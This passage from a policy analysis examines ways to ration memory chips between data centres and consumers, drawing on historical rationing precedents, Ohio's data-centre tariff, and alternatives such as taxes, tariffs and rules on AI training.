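Some shops already cap purchases. In November 2025, the Japanese retailer PC Ones limited customers to one unit of the few desktop memory products it had in stock, according to PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is now restricting PC memory purchases*. In Tokyo's Akihabara district, one shop limited groups to eight items. Another allowed each buyer two storage drives or SO-DIMMs (laptop memory modules) and up to four pieces of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese PC shops limit SSD, HDD, and RAM purchases to prevent hoarding*. In 2021, Best Buy required customers to come into the store for graphics cards and limited each person to one.

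These rules make small-scale hoarding harder. A reseller would need ten people or ten visits to get 40 modules from the second Akihabara shop, and a shop assistant might recognise a repeat customer. Requiring people to buy in person also keeps bots out, but it favours those who live nearby and can spare the time.

The Akihabara shop would negotiate a higher limit with customers who bought a whole PC. That exception makes sense, since such customers probably intend to use the memory, but a company could get around the limit by buying computers and removing their memory. The PC maker Framework went further than the shop and stopped selling memory sticks on their own in November 2025, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026).

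Shop limits can only share out the stock a shop receives. The Akihabara shops imposed theirs because deliveries had fallen short. Data centres buy directly from chipmakers or through server makers rather than from these shops, so a public limit on large buyers would have to apply much further up the supply chain.

### Shell buyers

Under a cap on data centres, a cloud company could ask another firm to buy for it. This shell buyer might be a new company with no factory, or a real electronics maker that orders more memory than it needs and sells the rest. Nobody appears to have documented an AI company doing this with memory, but AI companies have little reason to do it without a cap, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of what they would do under a cap.

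Large buyers could get around a purchase limit by using brokers who already trade chips. Hindustan Times described Apacer, a Taiwanese company that makes flash drives, taking out loans to buy chips whenever they appeared. Purism, a small American maker of computers and phones, contacts hundreds of brokers and buys lots of as few as five chips. Both are trying to keep their own products in stock, but under a limit, other firms could use the same methods to buy chips for data centres. Small manufacturers would then be bidding against shell buyers funded by cloud companies.

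In January 2026, the chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were asking customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, to make sure that demand was genuine and nobody was overbooking, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). Tom's Hardware suggested that fewer inflated orders could slow price rises in the short term and leave more chips for smaller customers, but might also prevent a large fall in prices later, because there would be less hoarded stock to sell off.

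These checks collect much of the information a government would need to find shell buyers. But the makers use them to avoid false orders that vanish in a downturn, and to them a shell buyer that pays in full and always takes delivery is a good customer. The checks also haven't closed the broker market, which was still busy in November.

Officials could compare the memory a firm buys with the products it makes. A PC brand that ships a million laptops with 16 GB each needs 16 million GB, plus a reserve for repairs and future production. If it bought 24 million GB, officials could ask to see the other 8 million in its warehouse. This check works well for large brands, because research firms already estimate their shipments. It works less well for module makers, which can truthfully say they sold everything to a distributor, so officials would also need the distributor's sales records.

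### Renting instead of buying

A company can also avoid a purchase limit by renting hardware. Suppose each AI company may buy 55 units, and one of them wants 70. It buys 55 and rents servers containing the other 15 from a smaller cloud company that is under its own limit. Data centres as a group still use 70 units, so the consumer price stays at 10.

Large AI projects already involve several companies. In October 2025 OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply its Stargate project, which could need up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that was about double the world's monthly HBM production at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A partner such as Oracle could buy some of that memory and rent out the finished servers.

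A limit on all data centres together, like the one in the worked example, prevents this, because memory counts towards the limit no matter who owns it. A limit that applies to the final user, as the November export rule does for Chinese companies, would also work if officials could see the rental contracts. But someone could still buy ordinary PCs as a consumer, put them in a warehouse and rent them out over the internet. The chips would never be resold, so checks on resale would miss them. Linking thousands of PCs is inefficient for training a large model but would be good enough for many smaller jobs.

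Households and small firms rent computing too. Burke and colleagues reported that Amazon has said publicly that more users than ever will consider its cloud services because hardware has become so expensive. They think someone starting a business that needs a powerful computer might now find it cheaper to rent one. A cap would make computers cheaper and cloud services more expensive, which would reverse that incentive. People who had switched to renting would bear some of the 468.75 that the example counts as a loss to data centres.

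## What happened when governments rationed other scarce goods?

No government appears to have capped data centres' memory purchases, so the best evidence comes from other goods. Since 1940 the American government has allocated metal, fuel, radio spectrum and medical supplies. Its controls worked best when officials knew how much of a good existed and who held it. They did the most harm when they held down the price of goods that people could easily resell.

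### Why wartime priority orders failed

During the Second World War, American officials first tried to direct scarce metal by rating each contract's importance to the war. Manufacturers had to complete higher-rated contracts first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains how the ratings stopped distinguishing urgent contracts from others. Officials tended to give every contract the top rating, A-1, so that nobody could blame them for a delay. Contractors could rate their own orders from suppliers, and they usually chose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added ratings above them.

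A rating moved an order up the queue but didn't limit its size. Suppose mills can make 100 tons of steel. If top-rated orders total 60 tons, the rating guarantees delivery. If they total 150 tons, a third of the steel ordered can't be delivered, and the mills can't use the rating to decide whose orders to leave out.

In the summer and autumn of 1942, conflicts between high-priority orders helped to close scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines for short periods, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history. Officials also had poor figures. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* cites a military estimate that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real requirement was nearly a million tons.

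President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to manage the war economy. The board tried to decide for itself how much material each manufacturer could buy, using reports of the firm's contracts and stocks. But the list of materials was long, the board had too few staff to process the reports, and some of its own officials opposed the scheme.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

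In November 1942 the board announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Most weapons needed at least one of these metals, so limiting them limited the whole arms programme. The plan worked in quarterly rounds:

- Manufacturers listed the metal in one unit of each product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gave instructions for these lists, called bills of materials.
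- Contractors added up their own needs and their suppliers' needs, and sent the totals to a "claimant agency" such as the Navy.
- Each claimant agency told the board how much metal it wanted. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
- The agencies cut their programmes to fit and divided the metal among their contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
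- Contractors passed the numbers on to their suppliers with each order. The mills filled orders that carried a number and reported their shipments to the board.

The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had 14 by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). One of them represented civilian buyers. Firms that sold standard parts to many customers could apply to the board directly. Anyone who cheated faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The Defense Production Act sets the same penalties today.

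In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27% more than the expected supply of 15.4 million. The board allotted 16.7 million, knowing that some would go unused. Agencies passed only 15.9 million on to their main contractors, because some plants lacked workers or equipment and some programmes had changed. If officials allotted exactly 100% of memory-chip output, some chips would likewise sit idle while other buyers went short.

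In 1944, the four military agencies got about 55% of carbon steel, while less than 1.5% went to civilian requirements, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944*. Separate agencies for farming, transport and housing also supplied civilians, so 1.5% understates what households received. But the Army often opposed even essential civilian production, such as farm machinery and spare parts for coal mining, Gropman writes. If memory were allocated based on national security, households could easily get low priority too.

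### What staff and data did the plan need?

The board employed 22,847 people at its peak in February 1943 and spent $86.4 million that year, equal to about 0.15% of the value of the country's munitions production. These figures cover all the board's work, so the metals plan alone cost it less. They exclude the cost of paperwork at private firms.

The government had more trouble finding qualified staff for the plan than paying them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that surviving files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing. Few people with experience of materials control were willing to move to Washington, and the plan didn't become compulsory until July 1943, eight months after it was announced.

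The board also needed a great deal of information, and sent industry 1,161 requests for data in 1943. The three metals it rationed came in about 50 categories, including 13 of carbon steel and 21 of aluminium. A single shipyard needed 763 kinds of steel plate and 455 steel shapes each month.

The military could tell if a contractor took steel for tanks and delivered no tanks. Officials checking how a PC maker used its memory would have no comparable customer to alert them to misuse.

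Even the government office that allocated aluminium for aircraft apparently overstated its needs and kept two sets of books for the first two quarters of the compulsory plan. Phone makers and cloud companies would have at least as much reason to exaggerate how many chips they needed.

### Did the plan speed up production?

Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan with the rise in munitions output from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the increase. Using monthly figures, they found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, both because orders fell, not because mills had run out of capacity.

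The two economists also tested whether output grew faster after the plan began, allowing for the number of unemployed workers who could still take factory jobs, and found no statistically significant effect. The estimates were positive for every type of munition except aircraft, so the plan may have helped a little. In shipbuilding, output per hour of labour rose by about 12% between the plan's compulsory start and the peak, and the plan could explain at most that rise.

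They think profit did more to raise output. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. The aluminium company Alcoa had been slow to expand, but it tripled production between 1941 and 1943 after the government offered profitable, low-risk contracts. This supports SEMI's argument that chipmakers need an incentive to build factories. It also suggests that a government can provide that incentive through guaranteed purchases, without letting prices rise freely.

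The case against the plan is weaker when it comes to how it allocated metal. Total output can't show whether landing craft got steel that would otherwise have gone to less urgent projects. The plan also replaced a more detailed system that had failed, and its main improvement was to leave most decisions to agencies and contractors. A plan for allocating memory chips would probably work better if officials likewise set each industry's total and let firms divide it.

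The government revived the plan during the Korean War. At first it covered only defence producers and the industries that supported them, and makers of cars and refrigerators had to "scramble for themselves", according to Time's *CMP for Civilian Goods*. Officials then extended it to civilian producers from October 1. A partial memory scheme could put the same pressure on the industries it left out.

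### Fuel controls in the 1970s

President Nixon froze most American prices in August 1971 for what he said would be 90 days, but price controls on oil lasted until early 1981. Deacon's *An Economic Analysis of Gasoline Price Controls* describes several price ceilings on crude oil, and rules that let refiners and filling stations raise their prices only in line with their costs.

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, officials also controlled who got the fuel. Suppliers generally had to meet the needs of priority users, such as farms and the armed forces, first. They then had to share the rest among their existing customers in proportion to past purchases, and ordinary motorists had to queue.

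*Price controls cause chaos*, by the economist Albrecht, reports that the United States was about 9% short of gasoline in the 1973–74 crisis, but that the Northeast suffered badly while the Mountain West had no shortage. Without price controls, prices would have risen most where fuel was scarcest, and suppliers would have sent more there. Under a price ceiling, they had no reason to serve a region that cost slightly more to reach. If a law fixed the consumer price of memory, chipmakers might likewise fill the orders of the customers who are easiest to supply and leave small firms with nothing.

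The economists Frech and Lee estimated that the time motorists spent queueing for gasoline was worth more than 50% of the pump price in 1974 and about 33% in 1979, according to National Review's *Forgetting the 1970s Gas Lines, at Our Peril* (2022). If a gallon cost 50 cents in 1974, the time spent queueing for it was worth more than 25 cents. Had the price risen to 75 cents instead, the extra 25 cents would have gone to oil companies, or to the government through a tax, whereas the time lost in queues benefited no one.

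### Resellers and new small refiners

Price ceilings on crude oil gave refiners that used cheap domestic oil an advantage over those that had to import. The government's entitlements programme made refiners with more than their share of cheap oil pay those with less, so a refiner that imported an extra barrel got some of its cost back. This subsidy averaged $2.35 a barrel from 1975 to 1978, according to Regulation's *Why Oil Prices Should Be Decontrolled* (1979). It encouraged refiners to buy more foreign oil, although the policy was meant to protect Americans from its high price.

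The programme also gave small refiners a bonus. Investors responded by opening small, inefficient refineries, which the industry called "tea kettles", according to Econlib, an economics website. A memory rule that exempted small cloud companies could similarly lead investors to create many of them.

Econlib describes a boom in oil reselling under the same controls. For most of the period, filling stations had enough fuel and no queues, but motorists still paid record prices, sometimes close to world market levels. Traders between the wells and the refineries took much of the saving that the ceilings were supposed to give consumers.

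### Natural gas and the customers who couldn't connect

Federal price ceilings on natural gas lasted from 1954 to 1989. For most of that time they covered only gas sold across state lines, so producers in Texas and Louisiana preferred to sell within their own states, where prices were higher. Other states ran short in the winters of 1971–72 and 1976–77, according to the free-market blog MasterResource.

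When natural gas ran short, pipeline companies cut customers off in an order that federal regulators set. Factories that could burn another fuel lost their gas first, and homes and small businesses lost theirs last. This order protected people who had no alternative. A rule for rationing memory chips could likewise put a medical-device maker, which may need months of approvals to change a chip, ahead of a company that can easily redesign its product.

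The priority order didn't help households without a gas supply, because many utilities stopped connecting new homes. *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market* used a model of household demand to estimate that an average of $4.6 billion a year was lost because gas didn't go to the homes that valued it most. That excludes the separate loss from producing too little gas. Allocating memory chips by past purchases would shut out new companies in the same way.

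The Cato Institute wrote in the 1980s that almost everyone who had studied the oil controls judged them a disaster, but that Congress and the public still wanted the power to use them again. Cato, National Review and MasterResource oppose price controls on principle, but the estimates for queues and household gas come from academic research and are harder to dismiss.

The evidence from fuel is strongest against price ceilings. A cap on data centres' purchases needn't include a price ceiling, and without one there would be no reason for shops to run out of memory chips. But the cap would still create two prices for the same chips, and resellers in the oil market profited from that kind of gap.

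### The cap on mobile operators' radio spectrum

Mobile phone networks need radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries their signals. From 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited any one operator to 45 megahertz (MHz) in each area, and it later raised the limit to 55 MHz in rural areas. About 180 MHz was available for these services, so the limit left room for at least four operators.

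The rule was simple to apply. An operator with a 25 MHz licence could add 20 MHz but couldn't buy a 30 MHz licence, because its total of 55 MHz would exceed the cap. The FCC also counted spectrum that a company held through significant stakes in other firms, which made the cap harder to evade through subsidiaries.

The FCC capped how much spectrum an operator could hold to protect competition. It reasoned that an operator with too much spectrum could shut out rivals, cut the quality of its service or raise prices, and called the cap a "minimally intrusive means" of preventing this, according to the Federal Register (1999). In 1999 it kept the limit for urban markets and promised to review it every two years, as RCR Wireless News' *FCC KEEPS SPECTRUM CAP FOR URBAN MARKETS* reported.

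The limit did restrict large companies. By 2001, Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream each held close to 45 MHz of spectrum in several markets (Nobel, 2001, *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*). President Bush's administration wanted to abolish the limit, arguing in a letter that competition was already vigorous and that regulators had other ways to stop harmful mergers (quoted in RCR Wireless News, *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal*).

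The FCC voted 3–1 in November 2001 to raise its spectrum cap immediately to 55 MHz everywhere and to abolish it on January 1, 2003. After that, it would review each large purchase of spectrum separately. The FCC said the 14-month transition would give it time to work out what guidelines and staff the reviews would need.

Observers disagreed about whether mergers would follow. Wagner (2001) said in *FCC Puts an End To Wireless Caps* that the decision made mergers possible. eWeek's *Tipping the FCCs Cap* said a merger between any of the largest operators would make no sense, because their networks overlapped too much. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, which cut the number of national operators from six to four.

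The cap had therefore probably prevented some mergers, but it is less clear that consumers lost when it ended, since the price of a mobile call kept falling. In a study for Verizon Wireless, two professors had credited the cap with encouraging competition. They also argued that it didn't determine how many operators each market had, because some competed with much less than 45 MHz.

Case-by-case review let the FCC approve a merger in most places and require the companies to sell licences where they would hold too much spectrum. It also gave companies less certainty, because they couldn't predict the decision from one number. For accelerators, a fixed cap would be easier to enforce, but officials would have to keep raising it as chips improved. Reviewing only the largest purchases would be more flexible, but each decision would invite lobbying.

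### Ventilators and masks in 2020–2021

When Covid-19 reached the United States, hospitals ran short of ventilators and of N95 respirators, the masks that filter out fine particles. The government used the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers' and to pay for new production. GAO, Congress's audit office, identified 43 such contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion. The priority orders covered about 181,000 ventilators and 166.5 million respirators, and suppliers had delivered nearly all of them by September 2020.

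These deliveries show that suppliers filled the orders, but not how many ventilators and respirators they would have delivered anyway or which other customers waited longer. Supply was also growing. In April 2020, for example, the Defense Department invested $133 million in respirator production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. A mask factory can add machines within months, but a new memory factory takes years to build, so priority orders for memory would mostly take chips from other buyers.

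The government also applied the Act's rules against hoarding to protective equipment, through a notice that took effect on March 25, 2020 (PubKGroup, *Defense Production Act Anti-Hoarding Provisions Invoked for Coronavirus*). The Justice Department charged a New York resident under the rules on April 24 and two more people on April 28. Similar cases might deter individuals from hoarding memory modules.

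By September 2021, agencies had used the Act and related measures more than 100 times for medical supplies. But GAO found that the health department had little experience with the Act and had to set up new offices to manage it. Officials who had never allocated computer chips would also need time to learn.

Priority orders help the firms that hold them. According to GAO, defence contractors suffered less than other companies in the materials shortages of 1973 and early 1974 because their orders had priority ratings. GAO recommended that Congress consider extending the ratings to other vital programmes, such as energy.

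Priority orders are now routine. Agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, including ratings for military aircraft and ships, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025). The system can handle so many, probably because rated orders are a small part of most suppliers' business. If carmakers, hospitals, phone companies and data centres all had ratings for memory, those ratings could become meaningless, as the A-1 rating did in 1941.

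### How closely do chips resemble these goods?

The table compares the four precedents with memory and accelerators. "State control" means the American government's power over supply.

| Good | Number of suppliers | How uniform it is | How easily buyers can resell it | State control | Was an end date believable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime metals | Many mills | Fairly; about 50 categories | With difficulty, because orders needed an allotment number | Strong | Yes, the end of the war |
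| Oil and gas in the 1970s | Thousands of producers | Very | Easily for oil; hardly at all for piped gas | Strong at home, weak over imports | No |
| Radio spectrum | One, the government | Fairly, within an area | Only with the regulator's approval | Complete | Yes, once the FCC set one |
| Pandemic medical supplies | Few for ventilators, more for masks | Masks fairly; ventilators less so | Easily for masks | Strong at home, weak over imports | Fairly, because demand would fall after the emergency |
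| Memory | Three main makers | Fairly, within each type | Easily | Weak, because most factories are in Asia | Doubtful |
| Accelerators | A few designers, which mostly depend on TSMC | Not very | Fairly easily, but large buyers are visible | Strong over American designers, weak over factories | Doubtful |

A good with few suppliers is easier to track, but each supplier has more power. A government that lost Samsung's cooperation couldn't replace its output, whereas wartime officials could turn to other mills or pay outsiders to build new ones.

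Memory chips are about as interchangeable as wartime metals were. DDR5 chips from different makers can largely replace one another, but they can't replace phone memory, just as steel plate couldn't replace copper wire. An allocation would therefore need separate totals for several products, though far fewer than 50.

The FCC could count megahertz for nine years without changing its unit, but accelerators vary much more, and each new generation is faster than the last. A limit on the number of accelerators would soon become too generous as chips got faster. A limit on their total speed would become stricter in practice as AI companies needed more computing power.

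Memory modules are as easy to resell as masks. The wartime remedy was to require an allotment number on every order. Chipmakers could likewise refuse memory orders without one, but they couldn't see what happened to the chips after delivery.

Accelerators resemble spectrum more closely, because officials can enforce a limit on holdings by tracking how much each large company has, not every sale, and the largest holdings are hard to hide. But spectrum can be used only where it is licensed, so an American operator couldn't avoid the cap by using frequencies in Malaysia. An AI company, though, can rent accelerators there to serve American customers.

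Memory chips differ most from the successful cases in how much control the government has over supply. The FCC created the licences it limited, and the War Production Board had legal power over the mills. American officials can control American buyers of memory but few of the factories that make it. Their position is closer to the 1970s, when they could set the price of domestic oil but not of imported oil.

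Temporary controls can last much longer than promised. The oil controls that began with the 90-day freeze of 1971 lasted almost ten years. In the Second World War, by contrast, firms expected controls to end when the war did. In September 1944 the War Production Board announced that it would lift most of them once Germany surrendered, although it later changed its plans.

Choosing an end date for a memory limit would be harder, because forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. Even if the law set one, companies getting cheap memory under the limit would lobby to extend it, and chipmakers planning new factories would have to guess whether Congress would agree.

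## Which other policies pursue the same aims?

Governments can protect household bills without stopping construction by making data centres pay for the grid capacity they reserve. Ohio has done this since July 2025, and some results are available. Lowering hardware prices is harder, because most alternatives to a purchase cap either take years to increase supply or only change who pays for the same chips. Rules on AI training and release could cover dangerous models that a halt on construction would miss.

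### Minimum payments for large data centres

If a utility builds lines for a 100 MW data centre that then uses only 40 MW, its other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, tries to prevent this with a tariff (a published set of rates and terms) for new data centres above 25 MW.

Suppose a company with no other new data centres in the area reserves 100 MW and connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network. The September 2026 tariff book from AEP Ohio (2026) sets these terms:

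- The company has up to four years to reach 100 MW. It must reserve at least 50, 65, 80 and 90 MW in those years and pay for at least 85% of each amount, so the minimum rises from 42.5 MW to 76.5 MW.
- For the next eight years it pays for at least 82.5 MW. At $6.74 per kilowatt, that comes to about $556,000 a month for transmission. Fixed customer charges add $26,800.
- Over 12 years the minimum is roughly $77 million, before smaller charges and the electricity itself.
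- Unless the company has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must provide security for half of that total, about $38 million, when it signs.

If the site drew only 40 MW, its transmission bill based on actual use would be about $270,000 a month. Data centres that signed before the tariff took effect must pay for at least 60% of their reserved capacity, which would be $404,000 a month. A half-empty site therefore pays about $152,000 a month more under the new minimum.

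The Ohio data-centre tariff sets a minimum on reserved capacity, which determines what the customer pays for wires. The full 85% minimum applies only above about 117 MW. WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026) instead describes the minimum as 85% of the energy a data centre says it will use.

The owner can leave a 12-year contract after nine years by paying three years of minimum charges, the same minimum it would have owed if it had stayed.

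The tariff is easier to enforce than many moratoriums because the utility already measures demand. The utility also counts affiliated companies' new sites together, so a developer gains little by splitting a project among several companies. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer can ask to transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data centre, but neither side may profit from the transfer. The ban on profit discourages speculators from reserving grid capacity to sell it.

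The minimum payments don't cover the cost of PJM's capacity auctions, through which data centres have added most to bills. A separate order is meant to protect Ohio customers who don't choose an electricity supplier, for whom the utility buys power at auction. A large data centre that suddenly joined this default service could raise costs for everyone on it. Since August 2026, data centres have had to give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of buying their power separately, according to VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026).

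### What happened in Ohio?

Before the tariff, about 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30,000 MW. When the utility asked them to pay for an engineering study, projects totalling about 13,000 MW continued, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Developers signed contracts for 5,642 MW, 19% of the original requests.

Many of the missing projects were probably never serious, since a study costs at most $100,000 and a 100 MW data centre costs at least $800 million to build. But developers also knew what the tariff would require later, which may have deterred some of them. Zach Miller of AEP Ohio said the tariff was working as intended (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

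Critics of the tariff disagree about what the fall means. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, says the 30,000 MW figure was speculative from the start, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff risks driving data centres to other states. The more speculative the original requests were, the less real construction the tariff could have driven away.

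The tariff has not stopped growth. AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 MW of projects to open by 2035. For comparison, WOWO reports recent peak demand of 8,000 to 10,500 MW from "all Ohio customers", presumably meaning AEP Ohio's own. More than two-thirds of the 18,000 MW comes from earlier contracts, so most of it probably falls under the weaker 60% minimum.

Nobody appears to have measured the tariff's effect on household bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says in *Ohio Customers Face Another $3 Billion Transmission Hit in 2026* (2026) that transmission prices have climbed for 15 years, largely because of utility projects that get little regulatory scrutiny. The association is a party to the dispute, but its point is fair, because a minimum payment helps share out the cost of new lines without limiting how many the utility builds.

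Other states set different thresholds. Georgia's rules apply above 100 MW, and a Wisconsin utility proposed similar terms from 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. Neither would cover a site of exactly 100 MW. In Ohio, a bill from a Republican and a Democrat would require contracts like AEP Ohio's statewide before construction starts.

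### Cutting demand in an emergency

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It makes customers above 75 MW contribute to connection costs and requires equipment that can disconnect them remotely in an emergency, Power Magazine reported.

Suppose a grid can supply 1,000 MW, and its customers need 950 MW in the 20 busiest hours of the year. A new 100 MW data centre would leave the grid 50 MW short in those hours. If the data centre halves its demand then, the grid doesn't need another power plant. The data centre gives up 1,000 MWh, or about 0.1% of what it would use in a year.

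Requiring data centres to cut their demand only in emergencies may save less money than this. It protects homes from blackouts, but planners will still build for the full peak unless they can rely on those cuts. Data centres may also switch to diesel generators, which relieves the grid but exposes neighbours to exhaust fumes.

The law didn't spare Texas its current pause on large grid connections.

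### Private power and permit conditions

A developer can put less pressure on the grid by building a power plant for its data centre at its own expense, but neighbours may then have to live with a gas plant as well as a data centre. The grid also needs protection if the private plant fails. Under AEP Ohio's rules, a site that takes 40 MW from the grid and 60 MW from its own turbines must be able to cut its demand by 60 MW instantly.

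A developer can also pay for new transmission lines. SB Energy has committed $4.2 billion, or $420,000 per megawatt, for transmission to a planned 10 GW campus at Piketon, Ohio, according to a press release from AEP Ohio (2026). The utility expects power to reach the site in 2029, but it and SB Energy still had to give regulators details of how they would recover the costs.

Neither kind of payment reduces noise or water use. A county can limit both in the permit and check compliance by measuring noise at the site boundary and reading the water meter. The Georgetown Climate Center suggests that officials try more transparency, consultation with residents, and measures to save resources and cut emissions before they consider a moratorium. Permit conditions let good projects proceed, but they work only if the county has the legal authority to impose them and the staff to check compliance.

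### A cap, a tax or a credit?

SEMI has suggested that Congress give credits or deductions to people who buy certain electronics. Another option is to tax data centres' memory purchases and return the revenue to households.

These policies can move the same chips while sending the money to different people. In the invented market used earlier, makers supply 100 units, and at a price of 10 data centres buy 70 and consumers buy 30. The government could move six units to consumers in any of three ways:

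| Policy | Price makers get from data centres | Price makers get from consumers | Makers' gain or loss | Government's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap data centres at 64 units | 13 | 8 | +120 | 0 |
| Tax data centres 5 a unit | 8 | 8 | −200 | +320 |
| Give consumers a credit of 5 a unit | 13 | 13 | +300 | −180 |

Under all three policies, data centres end up paying 13 for each of 64 units, and consumers 8 for each of 36. Consumers gain 66 and data centres lose 201.

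Under the tax, makers charge everyone 8, and data centres pay another 5 to the government. A cap splits the market price because data centres would pay 13 for one more unit but can't legally buy it, while consumers will buy the remaining 36 units only at 8. If makers can charge each group what it will pay, they keep the extra 5 per unit from data centres.

The credit would benefit SEMI's chipmaker members most. Consumers would spend it on a fixed supply of chips, which would raise the market price from 10 to 13, so higher prices would offset more than half of each credit. Taxpayers would spend 180 to give consumers a benefit worth 66. A fixed payment to poor households, which they could spend on anything, would raise memory prices less.

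If the government returned the tax revenue to households, they would gain up to 386 instead of 66. The tax would also let a data centre with an urgent need buy more chips. But if AI companies became willing to pay much more, they would outbid consumers again unless officials raised the tax, whereas a cap would still hold them to 64 units.

A tax on data centres' purchases still leaves an incentive to cheat, since a data centre would save 5 on every chip it secretly bought through a consumer. Officials should therefore collect the tax on the memory that data centres install, wherever they bought it. Taxing consumers' purchases at the same rate would remove that incentive, but memory wouldn't get cheaper. In the example, buyers would still pay 10, makers would keep 5, and the government would have 500 to distribute.

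The tax rate also affects whether makers build new factories. At a tax of 5, makers receive 8 a unit, so a new factory that can produce memory for 7 is still worth building. A tax of 12.5 would move as many chips as the earlier cap of 55 units but leave makers with only 5 a unit, so they wouldn't build the factory.

### Would tariffs on imported chips help?

A tariff on imported memory would probably make consumer hardware more expensive in the United States for several years. According to Mint, the Trump administration has been preparing one to encourage companies to build factories there, but it could raise costs for consumer-electronics companies as well as technology giants.

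American buyers import nearly all their memory. The makers can sell the same chips elsewhere, so they have little reason to absorb the tariff. At a hypothetical rate of 25% and the earlier contract price of $16 per gigabyte, the memory in a 32 GB PC would cost $128 more.

Who paid the tariff would depend heavily on what it covered and which companies it exempted. If the tariff covered loose chips but not finished computers, a PC brand could avoid it by assembling abroad, while a small American manufacturer would have to pay. If companies that promised to build American factories were exempt, the largest buyers might find it easiest to qualify.

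A tariff might also lead American data centres to buy fewer chips. But American households would pay the tariff too, so the chips the data centres gave up would be cheaper in other countries. New American factories could eventually offset some of the cost.

### More factories, Chinese memory and competition

SEMI wants Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026 and the administration to simplify environmental permits. New factories would lower prices without anyone having to decide which buyers should get memory chips. But they take years to build, and data centres might buy much of their output.

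An extended tax credit would also go to companies that already have strong reasons to expand, so it may do more to bring factories to the United States than to increase the number built worldwide.

SEMI also suggested a cheaper policy, faster federal approval for medical devices redesigned to use newer, more available memory. This could help hospitals within months, though it wouldn't lower phone prices.

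Chinese memory chips could reach consumers sooner than chips from factories that haven't been built yet. In July 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, urged the Commerce Department not to authorise American purchases of Chinese memory. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) quotes their claim that Apple and other American technology companies were seeking to buy from Chinese makers, some with ties to China's military.

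The two lawmakers argue that such purchases would fund military technology and make American companies dependent on China. They also fear that subsidised Chinese chips would destroy other makers' profits. Consumers might welcome lower prices at first, but they could be worse off later if Micron and its rivals stopped investing and China came to dominate the market.

Permission to buy Chinese memory would not by itself increase the world's supply. If Apple bought chips that CXMT would otherwise have sold to Chinese phone makers, those companies would need more memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Prices would fall and stay lower only if new orders led CXMT to expand, which the lawmakers want to prevent. They propose tighter export controls on CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker.

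The lawmakers' proposed ban on buying Chinese memory chips would cover AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure. It doesn't name phones or home PCs, although the lawmakers oppose Chinese memory sales more broadly. As a compromise, a government could allow the chips in consumer devices and ban them from servers. Device makers would pay less, but officials would have to watch for modules moving from PCs into data centres.

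Competition enforcement would cost far less than a tax credit. If a court found that the three big makers had colluded, it could make them compete and pay damages. Cases take years, though, and even competing firms can't quickly produce more when their factories are full.

### Rules on AI training and release

A government worried about dangerous AI could require developers to test their models during training, let outside inspectors check the results and obtain approval before release. It could also require them to protect the models from theft. These duties would apply whether a developer used a new data centre, chips it already had or rented computers abroad.

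Rules that apply only at release would come too late for some risks, because a company could use a dangerous model internally, or someone could steal it, before the public sees it. The rules would need to start during training. They should also depend partly on what a model can do, since better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to build a model with the same abilities.

Such rules would mostly burden a few AI developers and their customers, while a halt on data centres would also affect ordinary cloud customers. But officials can see a construction site from the road, whereas they need access to a company's staff and computers to check its training. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover later. Hardware records would still help inspectors find developers who hadn't declared their work.

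The table compares these policies with a halt and a purchase cap. The timings are rough estimates from the date a rule takes effect.

| Policy | When it could help | Who pays most | Main difficulty in enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction halt | Months for noise and water; years for bills or memory | Developers, workers and local taxpayers | Projects split up or move |
| Minimum payments | As developers sign contracts | Data centres | Older contracts keep their terms |
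| Emergency cuts | Once sites install the equipment | Data centres and their customers | Sites may run dirty backup generators |
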